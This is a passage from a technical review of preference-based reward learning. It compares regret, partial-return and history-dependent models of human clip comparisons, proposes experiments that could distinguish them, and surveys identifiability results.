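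They compared the two methods on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With clips from agents of similar skill, policy labels raised the average success rate from 51 to 68 per cent when the program compared every pair of clips. With clips from a mixture of better and worse agents, the average rose from 34 to 57 per cent. Much of this gain came from one task, picking an object out of a bin. On the original Contrastive Preference Learning data, the two methods' average success rates were within about one percentage point of each other.

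A program, not people, labelled the clips in these experiments, using regret estimated from a trained agent that always succeeded at the task. The results show that policy labels can help a learning program when the clips come from different agents, but they can't show that people judge by policy regret.

### Applying policy regret to language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to chatbots. Its method, RePO, scores each piece of text by Qπ − V*, where the state is the text so far and π is the language model that wrote it. The reward includes the standard penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

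Text generation doesn't involve the kind of luck that worried Cho and colleagues, because the next state is always the old text with the new piece added. Kim, Cho and colleagues therefore justify the score by how people judge, citing psychological research on how people imagine future outcomes and compare events with what might have happened. In their example, a person compares two unfinished pieces of behaviour, the first of which is on the best path but has earned nothing yet. Someone who imagines the first continuing well prefers it, while someone who imagines it continuing badly may prefer the second.

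This illustration fits bootstrapped return at least as well as it fits RePO. The reversal comes from what the judge expects to happen next, but RePO's formula uses what the model that wrote the text would actually do, so two judges with different expectations would get the same score.

The experiments did not test the illustration either. For general chatbot training, another language model, GPT-5-mini, scored complete replies, so there was no continuation to imagine. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. RePO clearly outperformed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With the larger of two models, RePO's win rate on the Arena-Hard test of chatbot replies was 60.1 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent for DPO. But KTO, a method based on a different psychological idea, that losses weigh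 more than gains, reached 63.9 per cent.

Kim, Cho and colleagues did use unfinished text in one further test. They cut the ends off correct mathematical solutions and added training pairs in which the full solution was preferred to the shortened one. This raised the smaller model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by five percentage points under DPO and left it almost unchanged under RePO. They conclude that RePO already has a human-like tendency to penalise unfinished reasoning. The researchers set the preference for full solutions by rule, however, so the test does not show how people would judge an unfinished solution that was going well.

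### How a poor forecast affects learning

The experiments by Assmus and colleagues also used simulated judges. In three robot-movement tasks, a program scored short clips using the true reward, with the reward the agent went on to collect in the recorded run as its forecast. Rival methods, including an online version of DPO, learned from comparisons of whole runs. When the tasks were longest, the new method beat all the rivals in each environment with at least one of the three clip lengths tried.

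They also used the method to make a language model's output less toxic. A toxicity classifier compared individual sentences by their own toxicity, without forecasting the text that would follow. The method did better than online DPO and about as well as P3O. Because the classifier's comparisons did not follow the preference model that motivated the method, the result provides little evidence about that model.

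Their analysis of clip length is more useful for understanding human judgements. When clips are very short, the judge's forecast makes up most of the score, so mistakes in the forecast have a large effect. Discounting reduces that effect in longer clips, but the judge can compare fewer of them in the same viewing time. In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with the available viewing time, as the analysis predicted.

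### People who trained a virtual dog

There is some evidence that people's judgements depend on how an agent usually behaves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

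The researchers told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples. In the first two rounds of training, a bad dog walked through the green cells, an alright dog took a long detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, so the workers all saw the same first step, but their ratings differed.

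| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this by the advantage of a step over the agent's current policy, Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), where Vπ(s) is the expected reward from following that policy. A detour is an improvement for a dog that usually walks through the green cells, but worse than usual for one that usually takes the shortest route. The trainer can't see the policy and has to estimate it by watching the dog.

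The explanation accounts for only part of the result. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is neither improving nor getting worse, so its advantage over its own policy is zero. But people rated it clearly below zero, and no better than the good dog that had started taking the detour. They may have been comparing each dog's route with the best route as well as with the dog's past behaviour.

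The people in the study were also rating single steps while trying to teach. A teacher may praise a poor pupil's improvement without thinking the work is better than a good pupil's. The study therefore shows that earlier behaviour can change how people rate a step, but it doesn't show how earlier behaviour affects their choices between clips.

The delivery game can't fill this gap, because its clips came from a list of possible moves rather than from an agent with its own policy. Participants may have imagined such an agent, but the data do not show what they expected it to do next.

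### When a clumsy clip lowers expectations

If people forecast an agent's future from what they have just seen it do, their choices can look as if their reward depended on history even when it does not. This is an inference from the models above. None of the papers makes this argument, though two come close. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling a judge who is unsure how the environment works and learns about it from the clip. Assmus and colleagues say that a person may come to understand an agent's behaviour by watching it and use this to predict what it will do next.

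In the road example, suppose a judge assumes that an agent is perfect until it makes a wrong move, and after that expects it to go the wrong way on one move in four. It would then get only half a cell nearer to the goal per move on average, so the judge expects it to need twice as many moves as a perfect agent. The reward is still −1 for every move.

The clips 5→4→3 and 3→4→3 both have a partial return of −2 and end three cells from the goal. A judge with a fixed forecast scores both at −5 and is indifferent. The judge who learns from the clip scores the clean walk, 5→4→3, at −2 − 3 = −5 and the walk with the mistake at −2 − 6 = −8, and so prefers the clean walk with a probability of 0.95.

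Both clips also end with the same move, from 4 to 3, which leaves the judge's score at −5 in the clean walk but raises it from −9 to −8 in the other. A researcher who assumes that people add up rewards would have to conclude that the reward for this move depends on what came before it. A single bit of memory, recording whether the agent has made a mistake yet, would account for the difference. A network with a hidden state, like those of Early and colleagues, could learn that bit and fit the judge's choices well, but its learned reward would change when only the judge's expectations had changed.

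The dog-training result is compatible with this inference but does not test it. People gave the same step a higher rating when the dog had behaved badly before, which may seem to contradict the inference. But in the road example, the move from 4 to 3 also adds more to the score after a mistake, because each cell of progress matters more to an agent that covers ground slowly. The clip as a whole still scores lower because the mistake has made the expected future worse.

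Regret also favours the clean walk, with a probability of 0.88, so comparing this pair of clips doesn't distinguish the two explanations. They differ in how much a mistake should matter. On the road, the regret of a wrong move is 2 at any distance from the goal. For the judge who learns from the clip, a first mistake lowers the score by 3 if the clip ends three cells from the goal, by 30 if it ends thirty cells away, and not at all if it ends at the goal.

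## Experiments that separate the explanations

Fit alone cannot show which explanation is right. A history-dependent reward of unrestricted form can reproduce any rule for scoring clips, including regret, so it will always fit people's answers at least as well as regret does, even if they judged by regret.

Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help separate the explanations. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this for models of environments with memory. If two models give the same probability to every result that a method of collecting data can produce, no amount of data from that method changes the odds between them. In one of their examples, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner cannot tell from the records whether delays last into the next period, but could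 test this by sending a single shipment straight after a late delivery. The argument also applies to models of judges, because if two models give every answer the same probability, each answer multiplies their likelihoods by the same number.

Murjani and Patel also show that two models can fit the data equally well even when the data cover every state. The same can happen in the corridor with the key and the door. Two-move clips can cover every cell and every move, but none is long enough to show the agent both fetching the key and reaching the door. If people add up the rewards in a clip without knowing what came before it, they never see the agent earn the bonus, so a Markov reward with no bonus fits their answers as well as the true reward does.

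To separate the explanations, researchers must ask people questions for which the models predict different answers. The four experiments here follow from the models' definitions. Nobody seems to have run any of them with people comparing clips of an agent, although some studies come close.

### Recombined clips

One experiment joins each of two beginnings that reach the same state to each of two endings that start from it, giving four clips. People compare the two beginnings twice, once with the first ending attached to both and once with the second.

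Under every Markov model discussed so far that has a fixed forecast, the ending cancels. For bootstrapped return, the difference between the two scores is

[reward in beginning A + reward in ending + V(end)] − [reward in beginning B + reward in ending + V(end)] = reward in A − reward in B

Regret is a sum over moves, so the ending also adds the same amount of regret to both clips. These models all predict that people's preference between the beginnings won't depend on the ending. Testing this doesn't require knowing the reward or the best behaviour.

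In the corridor, both beginnings can start and finish in cell 1. In one, the agent goes 1→0→1 and collects the key, while in the other it goes 1→2→1 and doesn't. The direct ending goes to the door by 1→2→3→4, and the roundabout ending goes by 1→0→1→2→3→4, passing the key first. With the direct ending, only the agent that fetched the key earns the bonus of 10, so a judge whose reward depends on the key prefers that agent's clip with a probability above 0.99. With the roundabout ending, both agents reach the door with the key, and the probability is 0.50.

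Real effects will probably be smaller. Suppose the preference is 0.60 with one ending and 0.75 with the other, which means that the odds double. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need

answers per ending = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150

That is about 300 answers in total. Telling 0.60 from 0.65 would take nearly ten times as many. The formula also assumes that answers are independent. If each person gave ten answers for one ending, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, each ending would need about 285 answers instead of 150.

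Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, in effect ran this experiment with dinners. They asked 51 visitors to a Chicago museum to choose between two plans for five Saturday nights. One plan put a dinner at a fancy French restaurant on the first weekend, and the other put it on the third. When every other dinner was at home, 88 per cent chose the third weekend. When both plans also included a lobster dinner at a four-star restaurant on the fifth weekend, only 49 per cent did. A score that adds up one value per dinner predicts no change, even if it weights the weekends differently.

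The museum visitors were planning their own pleasures over several weeks, and people may judge a few seconds of a robot's behaviour differently. Still, the shift was large enough that it is risky to assume people score a sequence by adding up the values of its parts.

Such a shift does not prove that reward depends on history. Loewenstein and Prelec explain theirs with a model in which each dinner has a fixed value, whatever came before it, and people add something for sequences that improve and for those that spread the good events evenly. Unequal weights can also produce a shift. If people count the worst moment of a clip three times, a stumble at the beginning counts three times before a smooth ending but only once before a crash. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing about equally eventful endings and stating in advance which one should matter.

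The reasons people give for their judgements can suggest which beginnings and endings to recombine. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) reports a study in which participants judged whether an agent behaved respectfully. They often relied on sequences of actions, such as whether the agent picked up garbage before collecting an apple. Test clips could begin with the agent either picking up the garbage or walking past it, and end with the agent either taking an apple or leaving it. If people simply give credit for tidying up, they will prefer the tidy beginning equally strongly whichever ending follows.

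The practical difficulty is getting two beginnings to arrive at the same state. This is easy on a grid, but with a simulated robot the position, joint angles and velocities would all have to match.

### Moving the goal

Another experiment keeps the clips the same but moves the goal, which neither clip reaches. Suppose the road has cells numbered 0 to 10, with the goal at 0, and people compare 5→4→3 with 5→6→7. The first walk ends 3 moves from the goal and the second ends 7 moves away. Regret predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 0.98. If the goal moves to cell 10, the remaining distances swap and the predicted probability falls to 0.02. Summed reward predicts no change if the reward depends only on what happens within the clip, whether or not that reward is Markov.

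This would be a cleaner test than Knox and colleagues' comparison of pairs with equal gaps in summed reward, because it uses identical clips and changes only what follows them. Their pairs contained different clips, so some other feature of the clips could have influenced the answers.

Bootstrapped return with accurate forecasts makes the same predictions as regret here, because both walks start in the same cell. Researchers can separate the two models by changing the value of the start. Suppose two agents each walk 5→4→3 on separate roads. One road has a shortcut that takes one move from cell 5 to the goal, but the agent on that road ignores it. The shortcut raises the start value there from −5 to −1, but the end value is still −3, because going back to use the shortcut would also take three moves. Ignoring the shortcut therefore has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts a 0.98 probability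 that people prefer the other walk. Bootstrapped return predicts 0.50. The weights that Knox and colleagues fitted to people's answers predict 0.67, and about 65 independent answers would be enough to distinguish that from 0.50.

Varying the goal's position may not separate the explanations, because a history-dependent reward that takes this position as an input could match regret for every position in the data. Researchers can instead fit the models to some positions and test them on others. They can compute the regret model's predictions for a new position from the reward and the map, but fitting an unrestricted reward to the other positions doesn't determine its values at the new one.

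The experiment also relies on people noticing and understanding the change. A variant changes only their beliefs. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, people who think the grid wraps around prefer a different clip from people who think it doesn't. Researchers could show everyone the same clips on the same map, but tell only half the participants that it wraps. Any difference beyond chance between the two groups' preferences would then have to come from what they had been led to believe.

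### Showing what came before

An experiment can vary what happened before the clips while keeping the clips and the goal the same. Participants watch these earlier events before each pair. Both clips in a pair follow the same events because some people may include them in their judgement. If those people add up reward, the earlier events add the same amount to both clips and cancel out.

Suppose participants compare two clips from the corridor, one in which the agent moves from cell 2 to the door and one in which it moves from cell 2 to the key's cell. Half the participants first see the agent fetch the key and return to cell 2. The other half first see it pace between cells 2 and 3 for the same number of moves. If the reward depends on the key and people add up rewards, the probability that they prefer the door clip is 0.50 after the pacing and above 0.99 after the agent fetches the key.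 If they judge by regret under the same reward, the probability rises from below 0.01 to 0.98. If the reward is Markov and depends only on position, the probability should be the same in both groups, whether people judge by partial return, regret or bootstrapped return with a fixed forecast.

The closest published experiment is the dog-training study by MacGlashan and colleagues, in which people's ratings of a step depended on the dog's earlier behaviour. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. But participants could also infer from the earlier behaviour how capable the dog was.

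The main confound in this experiment is inferred skill. An agent's past can change people's preferences by changing how well they expect it to walk later, even if reward doesn't depend on history. Suppose every move has a reward of −1 and people compare 5→4→3 with 6→5→4 by bootstrapped return. If they expect the agent to walk perfectly afterwards, the scores are −5 and −6, and they prefer the first with probability 0.73. If its past was clumsy and they therefore expect it to need twice as many moves, the scores are −8 and −10, and the probability rises to 0.88.

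Haskell separates the two effects formally by dividing memory into beliefs, which affect what a person predicts, and tastes, which affect what the person values. This requires extra conditions, because in some preferences the same memory affects both and no clean division exists. An experiment can get closer to a clean division by making the past uninformative about the future. For example, researchers could tell participants that a different driver takes over when the clip begins, and another when it ends. Clips that run to the end of the task are safer still, because no later part of the task remains to predict.

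### Clips with the same start and end

When moves are deterministic, two clips with the same start and end states differ in regret only by the difference in their summed reward, because their start and end values are the same. Their bootstrapped return differs by the same amount, even if the judge's forecast is wrong, because the error is the same for both clips. If people's choices between such clips still depart from summed reward, regret cannot be the reason.

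On the road, compare 5→4→5→4 with 5→6→5→4. Both clips start at 5, end at 4 and have three moves, so all these models predict indifference. But suppose people take 1 off when an agent retreats straight after advancing. That happens only in the first clip, and they will prefer the second with a probability of 0.73. The prediction is the same for summed reward and regret, because the best route from either end involves no retreat. (The pair 5→6→5 and 6→5→6, which contains the same moves in another order, cannot be used here because the clips start and end in different cells.)

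This experiment requires a reward fixed in advance, for instance by teaching it to participants. If researchers instead fit the reward to the answers, it can make the step from 4 to 5 worse than the step from 5 to 6, and so account for the preference without depending on history. Even with a fixed reward, a misfit shows only that something other than start and end values affects people's choices. It could be history dependence, unequal weights, or a value participants already held, such as a dislike of one part of the map.

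Some of the necessary data may already exist. Knox and colleagues' pairs for the delivery game included a category in which the two clips share a starting cell and a final cell, and both end the game. Their published losses combine these pairs with all the others. Someone could fit a reward scale to the other pairs, then use the public answers to measure how well summed reward predicts this category alone. However, the clips are so short that history has little chance to affect the answers.

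### Predictions of five models

The table gives the predicted probabilities for the worked examples. In the corridor, the Markov reward gives any agent 10 at the door, while the history-dependent reward gives 10 only to an agent with the key. In the moved-goal example, every move earns −1. In the clips with the same start and end, the history-dependent reward also subtracts 1 for a retreat immediately after an advance. Bootstrapped return uses accurate forecasts that do not change with what the judge sees.

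| Reward and score | Recombined clips: key-first beginning preferred (direct / roundabout ending) | Moved goal: 5→4→3 preferred (goal at 0 / at 10) | Changed past: door preferred (without / with key) | Same start and end: 5→6→5→4 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, partial return | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | above 0.99 / above 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Markov, regret | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.50 |
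| Markov, bootstrapped return | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.50 |
| History-dependent, partial return | above 0.99 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / above 0.99 | 0.73 |
| History-dependent, regret | above 0.99 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.02 | below 0.01 / 0.98 | 0.73 |

No single column distinguishes all five models. Recombining clips tests for history dependence, and moving the goal tests whether people look beyond the clip. Running both would distinguish every pair of models except regret and bootstrapped return with a Markov reward, which the shortcut test separates.

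The exact probabilities depend on the scale of the rewards, so it is more reliable to predict whether a preference changes and in which direction. Researchers should avoid pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, because a preference of 0.98 has little room to rise.

### Other reasons for a shift

People may see something in the video that the recorded state leaves out. If one beginning leaves a robot limping, two clips can reach the same recorded position even though the robot's actual state differs. Adding earlier frames to the record may not solve this. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) explains that when a hidden variable drives the observations, they can fail to be Markov however many past measurements the state includes. In a simulator, researchers can save the complete state where the clips meet and check that it is the same after both beginnings. If they suspect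 that a particular detail is missing, they can add it to the state and see whether the apparent history dependence disappears.

How people see the clips also matters. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that the first of two clips can serve as an anchor for judging the second, and that people may give extra weight to the end of a video and to its most intense moments. Showing the clips side by side, as that study did, avoids effects of their order, but people still see the end of each video last. On a grid, a still picture of the whole route would avoid that problem too.

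Even a reminder that events form a sequence can change people's choices. Loewenstein and Prelec asked Harvard students when they would like a free French dinner, and 80 per cent of those who preferred French food to Greek chose next month over the month after. When the choice also listed a Greek dinner for the other month, 57 per cent put the French dinner second. Listing a dinner at home instead had the same effect, although the students would have eaten at home on most nights anyway. Showing the past to only one group in an experiment could have a similar effect, so both groups should see a past of equal length. They should also answer the same question after the same training, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that both the question and the training can change how people judge.

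Inattentive answers pull every preference towards 0.50. If people pay less attention in one condition, perhaps because its clips are longer, their preferences will seem weaker there for reasons unrelated to the models. Researchers can measure inattention by including a few pairs with an obvious answer in each condition. But random answering cannot reverse a preference, so the predicted reversal when the goal moves is hard to mistake for inattention.

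Differences between people can be misleading in some of these experiments but not in others. With recombined clips, if each person's preference between the beginnings is the same for both endings, the average preference is too, provided that the same people or randomly chosen groups judge both. With the moved goal, suppose half the participants judge by regret and half by partial return. Their pooled preference for 5→4→3 would be 0.74 with the goal at 0 and 0.26 with the goal at 10. The figures would be the same if everyone gave the future about a quarter of its full weight. Telling these cases apart requires several answers from each person for each goal position.

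### Comparing models on new answers

These experiments can reject a model, but researchers will also want to know which remaining model predicts people best. The loss on held-out answers measures this, but even a perfect model will have a high loss if people disagree or answer inconsistently. If 60 per cent of people choose the first clip in a pair, the lowest possible mean loss is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 from predicting 50 per cent for each clip. Asking many people about the same pair shows how much of a model's loss no model of the clips could remove.

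Flexible models also need a penalty, because they can fit noise. One standard penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, is half the natural logarithm of the number of answers for each fitted parameter. With 600 answers, this is 3.2 units of log-probability per parameter. A free Markov reward for the corridor has seven parameters, one for each possible move. Adding a bit that records whether the agent has the key raises this to 13, which increases the penalty by about 19 units, or 0.032 per answer. The extra memory is therefore worth including only if it reduces the mean loss by more than 0.032. For comparison, regret improved on partial return by 0.047 per answer in the delivery game, with the same number of fitted parameters.

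The number of parameters is a poor guide to a neural network's flexibility, so the choice of test data matters more. If several people judged the same pair, as in the delivery game, a random split can put their answers in both the training and the test data, and a flexible network could do well by memorising them. Holding out whole pairs prevents this, and holding out all of a person's answers tests whether the model describes people outside the training data.

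The hardest test is to hold out a whole condition, such as one position of the goal. A network that takes the entire clip as input, but not the goal's position, might fit every answer collected with the goal at cell 0. It would then predict the same preferences with the goal at cell 10, where the regret model predicts that people will reverse their choice between 5→4→3 and 5→6→7.

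## What unlimited comparisons would reveal under each assumption

A preference model can predict every choice correctly and still leave the reward unknown, because different rewards can produce the same choices. How much of the reward a learner can recover depends on how the judge turns reward into choices.

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by it are enough to recover the right behaviour. They assume that the judge follows the model exactly, all clips have the same length, and every possible pair appears infinitely often. The learner may pick any reward and discount factor that minimise cross-entropy loss, which in the limit means any that give every choice its true probability. The model is identifiable if every such pick has the same optimal policies as the true reward, in every environment and for every clip length. Drago, Mussi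 and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, call explanations "observationally equivalent" if they give all the answers the same probabilities.

Knowing which policies are optimal does not uniquely determine the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) therefore list the changes to a reward that would leave the data unchanged, then ask whether the intended use can tolerate them. A change that preserves the optimal policies in one environment is harmless if the agent stays there, but it may alter which policies are optimal in a new environment.

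### Partial return: the need for noise

Knox and colleagues prove that the partial-return model can fail their test in three ways. One occurs when the judge never makes mistakes. In their example, an agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing gives a reward of −10. If winning gives 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should gamble. If winning gives 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should take the safe action. In both cases, a judge who always picks the clip with more reward ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, so we can't tell from the judge's answers whether the agent should gamble.

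The same failure can occur in a task with no randomness. Suppose an agent can leave a room in one move with a reward of −3, or in two moves that each have a reward of −1 in one version of the task and −2 in another. With one-move clips, the judge prefers either of the two moves to the direct exit in both versions. Yet the longer route totals −2 in the first version and −4 in the second, so it is the best route only in the first. Two-move clips would distinguish these versions, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar example for any fixed clip length.

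If the judge's mistakes follow the logistic rule, they supply the missing information, because their frequency shows how far apart two scores are. If the rewards in the gamble are divided by ten, a loss is worth −1 and a win is worth either 1.1 or 0.9. The judge then prefers the safe action to a loss with probability 0.73, and prefers a win to the safe action with probability 0.75 if the win is worth 1.1, or 0.71 if it is worth 0.9. The gamble is worth taking exactly when the judge prefers a win to the safe action more often than the safe action to a loss. At the original scale, the mistakes that provide this information are very rare. The judge picks the safe action over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9.

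Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of noise can reveal the reward of every possible transition exactly. Their judge compares clips of any length, including an empty clip that shows one state and no moves. If p is the probability of preferring a clip of one transition to the empty clip, the logistic rule gives

reward = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the road, a judge would prefer a single move to no move with probability 0.27, which gives a reward of −1. To recover the exact reward, the learner must know how noisy the judge is. Otherwise the formula gives the reward only up to a scale factor, which does not affect the best behaviour. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

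If the judge never errs, how much the comparisons reveal about the rewards depends on the environment. In one example, the judge is indifferent between taking one action twice and taking another once, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In other environments, the choices reveal only the order of the rewards and which of them are positive, negative or zero. The judge could still reveal whether the gamble is worthwhile by comparing it with the safe action before anyone knows the gamble's outcome.

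### Partial return: the constant and the discount factor

Even with noise, comparisons between equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. This problem spoiled some of the rewards learned from the delivery game. In the road example, adding 2 changes the reward for each move from −1 to 1. The best plan is then never to reach the goal, because no more reward can be earned after reaching it.

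The constant is harmless if every run from a given state has the same length, because it then adds the same amount to every run's total. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to a fixed length. Theorists who assume summed reward accept the ambiguity and work around it. Drago and colleagues describe a shift of the reward as the only ambiguity when the judge has a single objective, and *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) lists the unknown constant among the difficulties of its analysis.

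As in Knox and colleagues' simulations, clips that run past the end of a task can reveal the constant. Suppose the agent in one clip reaches the goal in one move and then stays there for no further reward, while the other clip shows two moves farther up the road. If each move has a reward of −1, the clips score −1 and −2, and the judge prefers the first with probability 0.73. If each move has a reward of 1, they score 1 and 2, and the probability falls to 0.27.

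If all clips have the same length, comparisons can leave more than an additive constant in the reward undetermined. Every two-move clip that stays on the road contains one move from an even-numbered cell and one from an odd-numbered cell. Adding 5 to the reward for every move from an even cell and subtracting 5 for every move from an odd one therefore changes none of these clips' scores, but comparisons of one-move clips would reveal the difference.

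One-move clips contain no information about the discount factor, because discounting reduces the weight of only the second and later rewards in a clip. Suppose an agent can take a coin worth 1 at once and finish, or make two moves with no reward and then collect 2 on the third. Waiting is worth 1.62 with a discount factor of 0.9 but only 0.5 with a factor of 0.5, so it is the better plan only in the first case. The judge's choices between single moves are the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner already knows the discount factor.

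### Why regret reveals the best behaviour

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable whether or not the judge makes mistakes. The proof assumes only that the judge chooses the clip with less regret more than half the time, and chooses each equally often when two clips have the same regret.

1. The learner considers every possible reward and discount factor, so its best fit gives every choice its true probability.
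2. These probabilities rank all the clips by regret. The fitted reward and the true reward therefore produce the same ranking.
3. Regret is never below 0, and it equals 0 only for clips made up entirely of best actions. Such clips exist under any reward, because an agent can always follow an optimal policy. The clips at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
4. An action is a best action in some state if and only if it appears there in a top-ranked clip. The ranking thus shows which actions are best in each state.
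5. A policy is optimal if and only if it uses only best actions. The fitted reward and the true reward therefore have the same optimal policies.

If judges follow regret, all three failures of partial return disappear. When a win is worth 11, a judge prefers the gamble to the safe action whether it wins or loses, and when a win is worth 9, the judge prefers the safe action either way. Adding 2 to every reward on the road would make it best to avoid the goal, so a judge with that reward would choose differently from one with the original reward. The discount factor affects choices even between one-move clips, because the advantage of taking the coin depends on how much the later reward is worth now.

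This works only if the judge is judging decisions. Change in expected return still ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, however large the win is. So when the judge makes no mistakes, it fails the gamble test just as partial return does.

The proof also shows that the information comes from the judge, who already knows which actions are best. The learner gets this knowledge from the top of the ranking.

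### Why regret does not reveal the reward

Potential shaping, which adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, leaves regret unchanged for any function Φ that is 0 wherever the task ends. Over the rest of a run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave −Φ(s), where s is the state the run started from. Every plan from s loses this same amount, so

new A*(s, a) = [Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [V*(s) − Φ(s)] = A*(s, a)

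On the road, setting Φ to minus the distance to the goal turns the rewards into the advantages, 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away. One person may dislike every move, while another dislikes only moves away from the goal, but twice as much. If both judge by regret, they make each choice with the same probability. Under logistic noise, these probabilities determine A* exactly, but they can't distinguish the two people because A* is the same for both.

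Skalse and colleagues prove that A* leaves one other thing open, which is how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. In the lottery from the first section, buying a ticket has a reward of 998 after a win and −2 after a loss, or −1 on average. A reward of −1 whatever happens gives the same average and therefore the same regret, so no number of comparisons based on regret would reveal whether the person would enjoy winning.

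The two ambiguities can matter only when the environment changes, because until then the optimal policies are the same. Suppose the goal lies to the left, and the learner records a reward of 0 for pressing "left" and −2 for pressing "right". It then trains a robot whose controls are crossed, so that "right" moves towards the goal. This robot would get −2 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each press of "left", so it presses "left" for ever and never arrives. With the true reward of −1 for either button, it would go straight to the goal. Shaping would have done no harm if the learner had recorded rewards according to where each move led.

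Recording outcomes does not solve the lottery problem. Suppose a new lottery pays out half the time, with the same prize and ticket price. Buying a ticket is now worth 498 on average. A learner that settled on −1 for both outcomes would still refuse to buy. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem has no natural limit. Call the reward for a win x and the reward for a loss y. The old lottery requires

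0.001x + 0.999y = −1

For any number L, some x and y satisfy this equation and make the new ticket worth L on average, so the comparisons provide no information about the ticket's value. We can remove the ambiguity by assuming that reward depends only on the state and action, but then we are also assuming that the judge does not care whether the ticket wins.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring the loss such an ambiguity could cause. They gather all the rewards that fit the data into a "feasible set" and choose the behaviour whose worst loss over that set is smallest. Suppose the learner knows that every outcome's reward lies between −1,000 and 1,000. The new ticket could then be worth anything from −500 to 499. Their rule would have the agent buy a ticket about half the time, and the agent could still lose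 about 250 on average compared with the better choice.

Skalse and colleagues point out that comparisons from a second environment can reduce the ambiguity. If the judge also compares clips from the new lottery with logistic noise, the learner finds that buying is worth 498 more than not buying. With the reward for not buying set at 0, the two equations have only one solution, a reward of 998 for a win and −2 for a loss.

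### Bootstrapped return and the Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a judge with false beliefs can still reveal the goal if the judge's preferences satisfy two axioms.

The first axiom concerns infinite futures and gambles between them. It requires some Markov reward to describe the judge's preferences, so that the judge prefers the gamble with the higher expected total. (Infinite totals need care, so the paper compares discounted totals as the discount factor approaches 1.)

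The second axiom connects those preferences to clips. The judge imagines that every clip continues under one fixed policy and one fixed rule for how the environment works, either of which may be wrong. The judge prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the gamble over futures that begins with the first clip to the gamble that begins with the second. The axiom also requires that, under the imagined policy and rule, the starting state doesn't affect how often the agent visits each state in the long run. A task with two permanent endings breaks this requirement, but it can be repaired by having both endings lead to a shared final state.

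The Alignment Theorem shows that if both axioms hold, there is a reward r and a forecast V whose bootstrapped return ranks all clips as the judge does. For every such pair, r alone ranks all infinite futures, and all gambles between them, as the judge does. The learner can therefore discard V and plan with r, using its own knowledge of the environment.

Marklund and Van Roy prove the first part by subtracting the long-run average reward that the judge expects from each reward. By the second axiom, this average is the same after every clip. The total reward the judge expects after a clip, measured relative to this average, is then a finite number, V, that depends only on the clip's final state.

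The second part compares clips that end in the same state, so V cancels and only the rewards matter. Suppose the best transition has a reward of 1 and the worst has a reward of 0. To measure a transition in between, the judge compares a long clip that repeats it with an equally long random mixture of the best and worst. If the mixture contains the best transition 60 per cent of the time and the judge prefers the repeated transition, that transition's reward is above 0.6. Longer clips and other mixtures narrow the range until only one value fits. This determines the reward up to a scale factor and a constant. The constant doesn't affect how futures rank here, because it adds the same amount to every infinite future.

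The mixture reveals the sizes of the rewards even if the judge never errs, whereas under partial return the judge's choices must be noisy to reveal them. But this requires clips that jump freely between transitions. The theorem allows such clips because it counts any sequence of states and actions as a clip, including sequences that the environment could never produce. In the gamble, the agent plays only once, so no real clip contains both a win and a loss. If the judge follows the logistic rule, shorter clips can be enough.

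### Why clips must start in different states

The theorem also assumes that the judge compares clips with different starts. If the two clips in every pair begin in the same state, the learner can shape the reward and hide the change in the forecast. Take any function Φ and define

new reward = reward + Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

new V = V − Φ

When the rewards in a clip are added up, the shaping terms leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). The new forecast removes Φ(end), so

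new score = old score − Φ(start)

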